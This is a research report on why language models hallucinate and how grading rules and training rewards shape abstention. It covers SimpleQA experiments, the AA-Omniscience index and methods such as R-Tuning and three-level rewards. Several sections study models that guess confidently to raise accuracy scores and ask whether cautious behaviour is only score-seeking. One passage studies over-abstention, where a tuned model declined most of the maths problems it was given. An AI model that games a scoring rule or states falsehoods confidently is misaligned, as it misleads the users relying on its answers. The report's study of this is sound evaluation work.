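SimpleQA results for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how accuracy can mislead. The table gives results from three runs. The first is from OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Kalai and colleagues, and the other two are from their Nature article.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
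|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| System card | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Nature, no grading rule stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Nature, no grading rule stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Nature, told that only right answers earn credit | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Nature, told that only right answers earn credit | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

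Ranking by accuracy would have put o4-mini first in both runs with no stated rule, although it gave about three to four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the order. In the Nature run, o4-mini's share of right answers was 4.6 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 56 percentage points higher, so GPT-5-mini would have scored higher with a penalty of more than about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer.

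When the prompt said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about six more right, so roughly one in ten of its extra guesses was correct. The gain put it ahead of o4-mini, but a user would also have received about 56 more false answers per 100 questions.

The comparison illustrates the incentive but doesn't show that it made o4-mini guess. The models differ in more than how OpenAI tested them, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy differed by six points between the two runs with no stated rule, more than the gap between the models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor on this test, so at least one developer was willing to accept slightly lower accuracy for far fewer errors.

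### An experiment with hidden and stated grading rules

Kalai and colleagues also tested which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces errors. They ran four reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
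2. The same model reads the question and both answers, and judges whether the answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

The check, done without retraining the models, relies on a model's tendency to give the same answer each time when it knows the answer and different ones when it is inventing them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

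In the closed-rubric condition, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers later scored the same responses with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt also stated the grading rule as partial credit for abstaining, such as 75% credit in place of a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. A smaller trial that described penalties instead gave similar results.

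The next table shows the results for penalties of 0 and 1, which correspond to accuracy and net score. Each cell gives the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Net score, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 | 71%, 73% | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 | 50%, 51% | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 | 49%, 51% | 22, 26 |
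| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 | 46%, 47% | 14, 17 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 points, when the rule was hidden. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. It improved every model's score at every penalty when the rule was stated. All 16 differences in the table were statistically significant.

Accuracy minus the net score is the share of wrong answers, so the table also shows what the check did when the rule was hidden. The figures below are for 100 questions and may be off by about a point because of rounding. The last column gives the penalty above which the check is worth using.

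| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 1, 30 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 7, 44 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 4, 49 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 33, 46 | 0.3 |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the errors. It removed only a third of Opus 4.5's, perhaps because that model already declined a third of the questions without being told to. For every model, the check prevented more wrong answers than right ones, and it was worthwhile for anyone who minds an error at least half as much as they value a right answer.

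The open rubric adds a penalty and tells the model the rule. The penalty makes the check worthwhile whether or not the model knows about it, since the check also raised all four net scores with the rule hidden. Telling the model the rule raised net scores even without the check, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4 and from 5 to 18 for GPT-5. For Grok 4 and Opus 4.5, stating the rule helped about as much as running the check with the rule hidden.

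Stating the rule also made accuracy a fairer measure. When the prompt told Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three models' accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.5 had declined so many questions that its ordinary accuracy score understated what it knew.

Without a penalty for errors, declining to answer makes no sense, so in that condition the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points. The gain shows that a system can adapt to a stated rule, but not that a check that causes abstentions can raise accuracy.

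At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have done better by declining every question. They generally declined more often as the stated credit for abstaining rose, but not enough to make up for their errors.

It isn't certain which OpenAI model the experiment used. The article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 with the same total cost, $2,778.56. The two models behave alike on AA-Omniscience, so the difference probably doesn't affect the argument.

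The experiment shows how the choice of scoring rule could change a developer's decision. It doesn't show that developers have rejected such techniques because of accuracy scores, or that they would adopt them if the scoring rule changed.

### Benchmarks, training rewards and human judges

"Grading" can mean public benchmarks, training rewards, or human judgments, and fixing one wouldn't necessarily fix the others. Benchmarks affect a model indirectly, by influencing what developers decide to build and release. Training rewards act on the model directly, by making some responses more likely. Human raters supply some of those rewards, and users judge the finished product by whether they keep using it.

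The evidence is strongest for training rewards, because Shi and colleagues suppressed and then restored abstention by changing what earned a reward. Santosh Vempala, who worked with Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk about their research that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, which destroys calibration. He proposed giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

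A developer can change its training rewards without waiting for anyone to revise a benchmark, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and their main proposal is to change how public benchmarks score models. That may be good advice, but it draws attention to a shared problem and away from the rewards each company controls. The two are connected, because a company that rewards caution in training may still fall in the benchmark rankings as a result.

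The claim that human raters reward guessing rests mostly on inference. A rater who compares two responses and can't check the facts may prefer a specific answer to an admission of ignorance. Zhou and colleagues found that people often missed errors in answers to hard questions, so some raters probably reward confident wrong answers without knowing it.

However, the Tülu 3 models' abstention generally improved during training on human preferences and fell during the reinforcement learning that followed. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Training on human preferences can evidently make a model more careful, perhaps when raters have time and instructions to look for errors.

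### Would users accept a chatbot that declines more often?

One objection to rewarding abstention is that it could drive users away. People use a chatbot to get answers, and if it often says "I don't know", they may switch to a rival that always answers. The rival's answer may be wrong, but the user may not find out until later, if ever. A developer would then have a commercial reason to keep its model guessing even if every benchmark penalised errors.

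In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro would have declined 30 questions in 100 with the consistency check instead of 1, and GPT-5 would have declined 44 instead of 7. Users would notice the change. The check also takes more computation, because the system has to produce two answers and a judgement for every question.

These figures overstate how often a cautious assistant would decline in ordinary use. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and the models in the experiment answered from memory, without web search. Many assistants now have search and could use it to answer many questions they would otherwise decline.

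Instead of bluffing or declining, an unsure model can give its best guess and label it as one, leave out a doubtful detail, or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues contrast the overconfident answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which gives less information but may be all that the model knows. They scored only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which they describe as a deliberate simplification. A measure that also gave credit for honest hedging would let developers reduce false claims without making their models decline to answer so often.

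The right confidence threshold for answering also depends on the use. A person trying to remember the name of a film may want a guess that is right one time in three, while someone checking a drug dose would not. Stating the stakes in the prompt would let one model serve both. This helps less in everyday conversation because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify how confident the model should be before it answers.

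None of these replies shows what users would do. The experiment didn't measure whether people trusted or abandoned a more cautious model. Some developers have released models that decline often, such as xAI's Grok 4.20, so they were evidently willing to take the risk, but the release alone doesn't show how customers reacted.

If the objection is right, it weakens the case for changing benchmarks more than it weakens the claim that grading pushes models to guess. Users' preference for confident answers would also push models to guess, and better benchmarks could only partly offset that. Benchmarks might still help by making errors visible to people who can't check the answers themselves, especially businesses that compare models before buying.

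### What happened when a leading index began to count hallucinations

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, which many developers cite when they release a model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the index. The addition gives a rough test of the claim that changing influential scores changes models' behaviour. The initial hallucination rates were 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 85% for Gemini 3 Flash, 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1.

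The weight was small but large enough to affect the rankings. When the new version launched, GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, followed by Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its hallucination rate from 88% to 50% without losing accuracy, it would have gained about 2.4 points and moved close to first place.

The index also set an unusually high bar for guessing, at least within this one test. Let *a* be a model's accuracy, *h* its hallucination rate, and *A* and *H* the index points available for accuracy and for avoiding hallucinations. Leaving aside partly correct answers, answering one more question that the model would otherwise have declined raises the expected index score only if the chance of being right exceeds

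*H* / (*A*(1 − *a*) + *H*(1 − *h*)).

For a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, the confidence threshold for answering was 91% under the January weights. It would be 50% under the net score and zero under plain accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's threshold under the January weights was above 100%, so even a guaranteed correct answer to a question it had been declining would have slightly lowered its index score, because its hallucination rate would have risen faster than its accuracy.

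Hallucination rates fell sharply for some developers but not across the industry, which suggests that developers responded differently to these incentives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Xiaomi's update to MiMo-V2-Flash had rates between 34% and 50%, down from about 90% for their predecessors. By April, according to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate at 17%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was among the lowest at 25%.

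Other developers' hallucination rates changed little, rose, or fell only for a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April, but its hallucination rate was about 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. The largest Qwen3.5 model's rate was 89% in March. Anthropic's rate fell from about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 36% for Opus 4.7 in April, then rose again. In August, the leaderboard run by Jackson and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 first, with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43, and Claude Opus 5 second, with 61% and 37. Those figures imply hallucination rates of about 63% and 62%. Both models led by answering more questions correctly, so a developer could do well on the test without making its model much more likely to decline to answer.

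The mixed results show that developers didn't all respond in the same way, but not whether the index caused the falls. Artificial Analysis (2025) published the benchmark on 16 November 2025, so developers had time to respond before January. Some changes came too early to be responses. GPT-5.1's rate was already about 30 points below GPT-5's in the benchmark's first published results. GPT-5.2, released after the benchmark but before the index included it, returned to 80%, the opposite of what the incentive would be expected to produce.

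Every developer could see the AA-Omniscience index, so there was no comparison group. Over the same months, developers may also have responded to customers' complaints, the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, or results from their own tests. Anthropic reported a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, yet that model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was almost the same as Opus 4.5's. The highest hallucination rates had the most room to fall. Developers don't usually disclose what they changed to reduce errors, or why.

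A later change to the index could provide another test of the effect. The current version counts accuracy twice as heavily as avoiding hallucinations. For the model in the example above, this lowers the threshold for guessing from 91% to 59%. If developers tune their models to the index, models released after the change should decline less often than they otherwise would. But other influences will also change, and Artificial Analysis introduced a new set of questions around the same time, so even this comparison would be hard to interpret.

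Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained or selected with a penalty for errors and one without. Testing new models on abstention benchmarks that no leaderboard features would also help. If a developer's newer models hallucinated less on AA-Omniscience but not on a private test of similar difficulty, they had probably learned to do well on that benchmark rather than become more careful in general.

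### Restraint or pursuit of the score

A model that declines to answer more often when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers may have become more careful about making false claims, or it may only be choosing the response that earns more points. The two would look the same in a test with a stated scoring rule, but would differ when nobody mentions a score, as is usual when people use a model.

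Kalai and colleagues treat sensitivity to the grading rule as a strength. They want a model to guess when the user asks for a guess and to abstain when errors have serious consequences, just as a good student adapts to an exam's marking scheme. GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers counted, which was in effect a request to guess. On this view, it behaved correctly when it almost stopped declining to answer, even though its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

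The same result shows that such a model's caution is easy to remove. GPT-5-mini's knowledge didn't change between the two runs, but one instruction removed nearly all its caution. A business might do the same by accident if it told the model to always give its best answer, perhaps to make a product seem more helpful.

The closed-rubric condition, which states no scoring rule, better indicates what models do by default. In it, Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, GPT-5 about 7%, Grok 4 about 4% and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Opus 4.5 can't have been responding to a penalty in the prompt, because there was none. Its caution may still have come from a reward during training, but so does much of an assistant's behaviour, and a habit that persists without a stated score is closer to what people mean by restraint.

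Anyone who suspects that models merely pursue the score is also assuming that they are good at it. A model that could judge its chances and apply the rule would never have a negative expected score, because declining everything earns zero. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero. Either they were too confident in their answers, or they misapplied the stated rule when deciding whether to answer. Earlier experiments found models misapplying such rules. Whether Moon's small models declined depended more on the prompt's format than on its stated threshold, and GPT-4o was more cautious than its threshold required in tests by Kumaran and colleagues.

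A more informative test would describe the consequences of an error without giving a score. One prompt might ask for an elevator's weight limit because someone is about to load it with heavy equipment, and another might ask for the same figure for a pub quiz. A model that declined more often in the first case would be responding to the harm an error could do rather than to a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each question could measure this ability, though they note that different harms are difficult to assess. Their experiment used the same factual questions and changed only the scoring rule.

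## Can training teach a model to say that it does not know?

Shi and colleagues taught models to decline defective maths problems by mixing some into the training data. But the wording of a question about an obscure person's birthday doesn't show whether a model should decline it, because that depends on what the model has stored. Training a model to decline such questions therefore has to start from a record of what it gets right and wrong.

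### Fine-tuning on examples that decline

*R-Tuning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early method of this kind. The researchers asked a model questions with known answers and checked its responses. They then fine-tuned it on the same questions with the correct answers, adding a statement that it was sure where it had been right and a statement that it was unsure where it had been wrong.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned chat models on similar examples, then counted how often a tuned model declined questions it couldn't answer and how often it declined questions it had answered correctly before the tuning. The second count measures over-abstention against the model's own earlier performance, which suits ordinary factual questions better than using a fixed list of answerable questions.

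Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a stricter recipe when they needed a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the 256 responses is right, replace the reference answer with "I don't know". Otherwise keep the reference answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs.

The recipe counts a question as unknown only if the model gets it wrong in all 256 attempts. A question that it gets right even once keeps its true answer, so the training still encourages the model to answer questions that it nearly always gets wrong. In another version, the researchers replaced the reference answers with the model's own chains of thought. They picked one that ended in the right answer or, for questions the model never got right, one that ended in "I don't know".

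### Training a model to predict its own success

A model can also learn to estimate its chance of being right and abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. The P(IK) experiments by Kadavath and colleagues were an early example. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict whether its own answers had been graded right or wrong. Fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers outperformed methods that needed no such training, including asking the model how sure it was.

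This works because a suitable penalty makes honesty the best policy. Under the Brier score, a model that states confidence *c* when its chance of being right is *p* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²,

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. With a 30% chance of being right, a model that says 30% expects a penalty of 0.21, and one that says 90% expects 0.57. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2026) adds a term of this kind to the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model earns credit for accurate confidence as well as for right answers.

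Developers can use an estimate of this kind to set different thresholds for different uses, but the model doesn't start declining to answer until a developer turns the estimate into a rule. That rule can sit outside the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of unchanged models. For models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, the classifier also made better decisions than the models themselves.

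### A reward with three levels

Reinforcement learning can build the threshold into the model. The reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward over a set of questions is the net score divided by 100, so training directly maximises the net score.

In the experiments by Wei, Yang and colleagues, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. (It also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of each push but not its direction.)

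The next table covers an invented model that attempts each of four questions ten times. It declines four times and answers six times on every question, but the number of right answers varies. The middle columns show how far the reward for declining is above or below the average for the ten attempts, first when everything except a right answer earns −1 and then when the reward has three levels.

| Chance that an answer is right | Right, wrong, declined | Declining, two levels | Declining, three levels | What three-level training favours |
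|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 5, 1, 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | Answering |
| 50% | 3, 3, 4 | −0.6 | 0 | Neither |
| 17% | 1, 5, 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Declining |
| 0% | 0, 6, 4 | 0 | +0.6 | Declining |

With two levels, declining never beats the average, even on the question the model always gets wrong. With three levels, declining beats the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the trained model should decline the last two questions.

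On the 17% question, the one right answer scores 1.4 above the average, more than declining does. The model should therefore give that answer every time if it can learn to, and practice on the question may teach it the fact. On a new question with the same odds, the model can't tell which of its candidate answers is right, so declining is its best choice.

Wei, Yang and colleagues found roughly this behaviour during training. The share of abstentions rose steadily in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. With two reward levels, abstention dropped quickly to almost nothing.

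### What each method did to the same two models

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in each of these ways, using factual questions from CRAG. They then tested the models on other CRAG questions and on three more question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Most questions in Natural Questions need one fact, while those in the other two sets need several facts in combination. A larger Llama model graded the answers, and two other graders gave much the same results.

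The table gives averages over the four sets when the models answered from memory. Each cell lists the percentages right, wrong and declined. The declined percentage is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 22.7, 61.4, 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8, 75.2, 0.0 | 21.3, 78.7, 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9, 33.5, 46.6 | 9.8, 11.3, 78.9 |
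| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 31.7, 56.8, 11.5 | 23.8, 48.4, 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, two levels | 36.7, 63.3, 0.0 | 28.6, 70.6, 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, three levels | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 | 18.6, 12.9, 68.5 |

The three-level reward cut Llama's errors by more than half and reduced its right answers by about one per 100 questions. R-Tuning made Llama decline to answer almost as often, but it produced 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the three-level reward did. Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning preserved Llama's accuracy but did not reduce its errors.

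Much of R-Tuning's loss of accuracy probably comes from fine-tuning itself, because fine-tuning on correct answers also lowered accuracy in both models. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that training a model to reproduce answers it doesn't know teaches it to write beyond its knowledge. They built their own version of R-Tuning to compare with their method, so their results may not show R-Tuning at its best.

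They also tried adding the list of unknown questions to the three-level reward, with +1 for declining any question the model had failed 256 times. This lowered the average net score with retrieved documents from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list becoming outdated as the model's knowledge changes during training. The plain three-level reward needs no list, since each new group of attempts shows how often the model is currently right.

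### How many right answers the caution costs

The results don't support the conclusion by Wei, Yang and colleagues that their method makes models decline only when they lack the knowledge. The two-level version is a fairer measure of what a model could have answered, because it had the same kind of training and almost never declined. Llama got 36.7% right with two levels and 31.0% with three, so with three levels it may have withheld about one in six of the right answers it could have given. For Qwen the figures were 28.6% and 18.6%, or about one in three.

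Some of those lost answers were lucky guesses, which are no real loss. The trade was also good by most standards. Per 100 questions, Llama gave about 43 fewer wrong answers and six fewer right ones, while Qwen gave 58 fewer wrong answers and ten fewer right ones. A user would prefer either two-level model only if they valued getting a right answer more than five times as much as avoiding a wrong one.

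Changing the reward for declining moves the threshold for answering. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining *r*, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*) / 2. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with three values of *r* and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt. The shares of right answers and the last column are calculated from their figures.

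| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 made the model decline about nine more questions in 100, and it lost only one right answer. Raising the reward again to 0.5 made it decline about ten more, six of which it would have answered correctly. That is close to what the thresholds imply, because a model whose threshold rises from 50% to 75% should stop giving answers whose chance of being right is between those two figures. This suggests that Llama had learned to rank its answers reasonably well. The comparison is rough because the results for each reward come from a separately trained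 model.

The paper calls the neutral reward the best balance, and it is best by the net score, which penalizes an error as heavily as that reward does. If errors were penalized three times as heavily, the 0.5 version would be the best choice and the only one of the three that does better than declining every question.

### New subjects

Training on one set of questions also reduced errors on others, though unevenly. Without documents, training Llama on CRAG with the three-level reward cut its error rate from 44.5% to 16.3% on CRAG, from 49.2% to 30.9% on Natural Questions, and from 53.9% to 18.9% on HotpotQA. Accuracy hardly changed on any of these sets.

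MuSiQue was the hardest dataset. Llama declined about three quarters of the questions, got 8.2% right and got 16.0% wrong, so about a third of its answers were right. With a threshold of 50%, it should have declined most of the questions it answered. On a smaller group of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of the questions in that group wrong.

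All of these sets test factual knowledge. Wei, Yang and colleagues also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not used in the training. The original model solved 83.0% and got 16.3% wrong. After three-level training it solved 84.6%, got 12.7% wrong and declined 2.7%, so learning to decline trivia questions did not make it solve fewer maths problems.

R-Tuning transferred far worse. The tuned model declined 91.3% of the maths problems and solved 2.4%, which was extreme over-abstention relative to what the original model could solve. But ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to factual questions had already cut accuracy on these problems to 16.3%, so the R-Tuned model may have declined many problems that it could no longer solve. In that case, its loss of maths ability was a bigger problem than its over-abstention.

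The three-level reward sometimes reduced wrong answers mainly by increasing right ones, rather than by making the model decline more often. On CRAG's comparison questions ("Which is larger, A or B?"), which encourage guessing, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and right answers rose from about half to 69%, while the share declined rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. A blind guess between two options has an even chance of being right, so a reward with a 50% threshold gives a model no reason to decline. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 100 questions, too few for much precision.

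Luo and colleagues cite earlier research that found it hard to transfer abstention learned through fine-tuning from one subject or model to another.

### The examples that teach the habit

An assistant's fine-tuning data usually contains many thousands of examples, most of which have nothing to do with admitting ignorance. Luo and colleagues traced the habit to individual examples with influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They collected 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the premise is false. One asked how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They then calculated, for every training example *z*,

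influence of *z* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *f* measures how much probability the model gives to the declining responses to those questions, and *L*(*z*) is the training penalty on the example. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how the penalty changes with each of the model's parameters. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the overall penalty, which determines how far the parameters would move. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters to reduce the penalty. A positive influence means giving the example more weight should make the model more likely to decline.

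One example with high positive influence asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the sample answer explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. The question about two pieces of music came from the bottom of the ranking.

To test the ranking, Luo and colleagues retrained four models (OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion) from the same starting point and with the examples in the same order. Only the treatment of the selected 2.5% differed. If the estimates were right, doubling the weight of the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have increased abstention, but sometimes it reduced abstention, and trying other weights didn't help.

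Rewriting the sample answers did work, and it had a much larger effect with these examples than with randomly chosen ones. Rewriting the helpful examples often produced a large early change that faded during training, while the effect of rewriting the harmful ones tended to grow. For Gemma, however, rewriting the harmful examples did not produce the largest final change.

For a developer, what the sample answers say matters more than how heavily the examples count in training. If an example invites an admission of ignorance but gives a confident answer, replacing that answer with "I don't know" teaches the model to admit ignorance, whereas deleting the example only stops it from teaching the wrong response. The study mainly measures the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, which a model could raise by declining everything. Luo and colleagues report that the changes stayed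 concentrated on the intended behaviour and didn't damage the models' other abilities.

### How later training wears the habit away

Because of the same sensitivity, a cautious model can lose its caution when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. In experiments by Wei, Yang and colleagues, the released Llama and Qwen models declined about 15% of the factual questions. After fine-tuning on examples that all ended in a correct answer, neither model declined any, even though no example instructed them to stop admitting ignorance.

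Besides making Llama less willing to decline, this training made it less useful to sample several responses and take the most common one. Before the training, using more samples in this vote raised accuracy and abstention and reduced errors. After fine-tuning on answers or two-level reinforcement learning, voting brought little improvement, and with many samples the trained models could make more errors than the original. Disagreement among a model's answers had been a usable sign of ignorance, but it no longer led to abstentions.

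Kirichenko and colleagues saw a related loss in the Tülu 3 models, which abstained much less often on questions with missing information after the first stage of fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to decline with a three-level reward still does so after fine-tuning on something else. Until someone runs that test, a company that fine-tunes a cautious model on its own data has good reason to measure abstention again afterwards.

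### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6.1 Terra

Commercial developers rarely describe how they train models to admit ignorance. OpenAI was unusually specific when it described rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't finish impossible tasks. More often, developers publish only a result, as OpenAI did on 26 October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model below its flagships, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

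Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared Terra with its predecessor on an internal benchmark of prompts that tend to induce errors. The figure for GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort is calculated from the reported 18-point fall.

| Reasoning effort | Error rate, GPT-5.6 Terra | Error rate, GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
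| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

These are large reductions, of about 69% at low effort and 81% at maximum, but Clubic's *GPT-6.1 Terra* notes that the figures come only from OpenAI's own evaluations. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations.

The reported error rates also don't show whether Terra answers more questions correctly or declines more of them. At low effort, 37 prompts in 100 stopped producing errors, and the new model may have answered all of them correctly, declined them all, or done some of each. OpenAI says that Terra is more likely than its predecessor to disclose its limitations and anything blocking its work, but that describes how it reports on tasks and is little evidence of how it responds when it can't recall a fact such as a date.

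Both Terra models made fewer errors at maximum effort than at low effort, whereas most models on AA-Omniscience made more errors when they reasoned longer. The tests probably measure different things, since extra reasoning can help a model notice a trap in a prompt.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、日常業務向け「GPT-6.1 Terra」発表 視覚推論やPC操作を改善* (2026) adds that Terra's 4.3% is about the same as Astra's and Sol's. If Terra is the smaller model, as its price suggests, size made little difference to errors on this test after training. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so this comparison is weaker than one between open models.

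### Abstention at a fixed size

Training can greatly change how often the open models abstain, even when their size stays the same. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, declined between 0% and 48.5% of questions depending on its training, and Qwen, with 7 billion, declined between 0% and 78.9%. The Llama 3.1 family abstained about equally often on AbstentionBench at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so a fifty-fold increase in size affected abstention less than a change of reward did.

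The three-level reward made the models answer less often but more accurately. Among the answers they chose to give, the share that were right rose from 38% to 60% for Llama and from 27% to 59% for Qwen. Random abstention would not have changed these shares, so the models must have been distinguishing between questions. They probably did this with information they already had, since sampling and voting had drawn out some of it before any training.

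The model's knowledge still limited what the training could achieve. The training could turn a wrong answer into an admission of ignorance, but on MuSiQue, where Llama knew very little, the trained model's net score was −7.7, lower than if it had declined every question.

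## Does admitting ignorance carry over to web search, long conversations and agent work?

Most of the tests so far asked the model to recall a single fact without looking anything up. People also use assistants to research a legal question over several messages, answer from a set of documents, or complete tasks with software tools. In a long response, a model can answer most of a question, leave out one doubtful detail and flag another. Graders have to check individual claims, because labeling the whole response right, wrong or declined would miss these differences.

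### How HalluHard checks a conversation

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that models would probably have seen the papers in training. Half of those papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

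For law, research and medicine, the grading system works in four steps:

1. Extract individual claims from the responses, each with its cited source, and sample up to five per response.
2. Search the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, until there is enough to judge the claim.
3. Fetch the full text of the most useful pages, including PDFs, and select the relevant passages.
4. Decide whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

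Reading the full text matters because a model can cite a real paper and misreport it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its answers are meant to stay the same over time. For programming, the grader reads the whole response and marks it as faulty if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

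Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses on research questions. The automatic grader agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so the task is hard for people too. The check covered only one of the four fields.

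Fan and colleagues use "hallucination rate" differently from Artificial Analysis. In three of the fields, they report the share of checked claims that failed, which is best called a claim error rate. In programming, they report the share of responses with at least one fault. A model that declines to answer makes no claims, so its response drops out of the count. A true claim also fails if the model attributes it to a source that doesn't contain it.

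### What web search changed

The table gives these rates in percent for some of the models tested. The average weights the four fields equally.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
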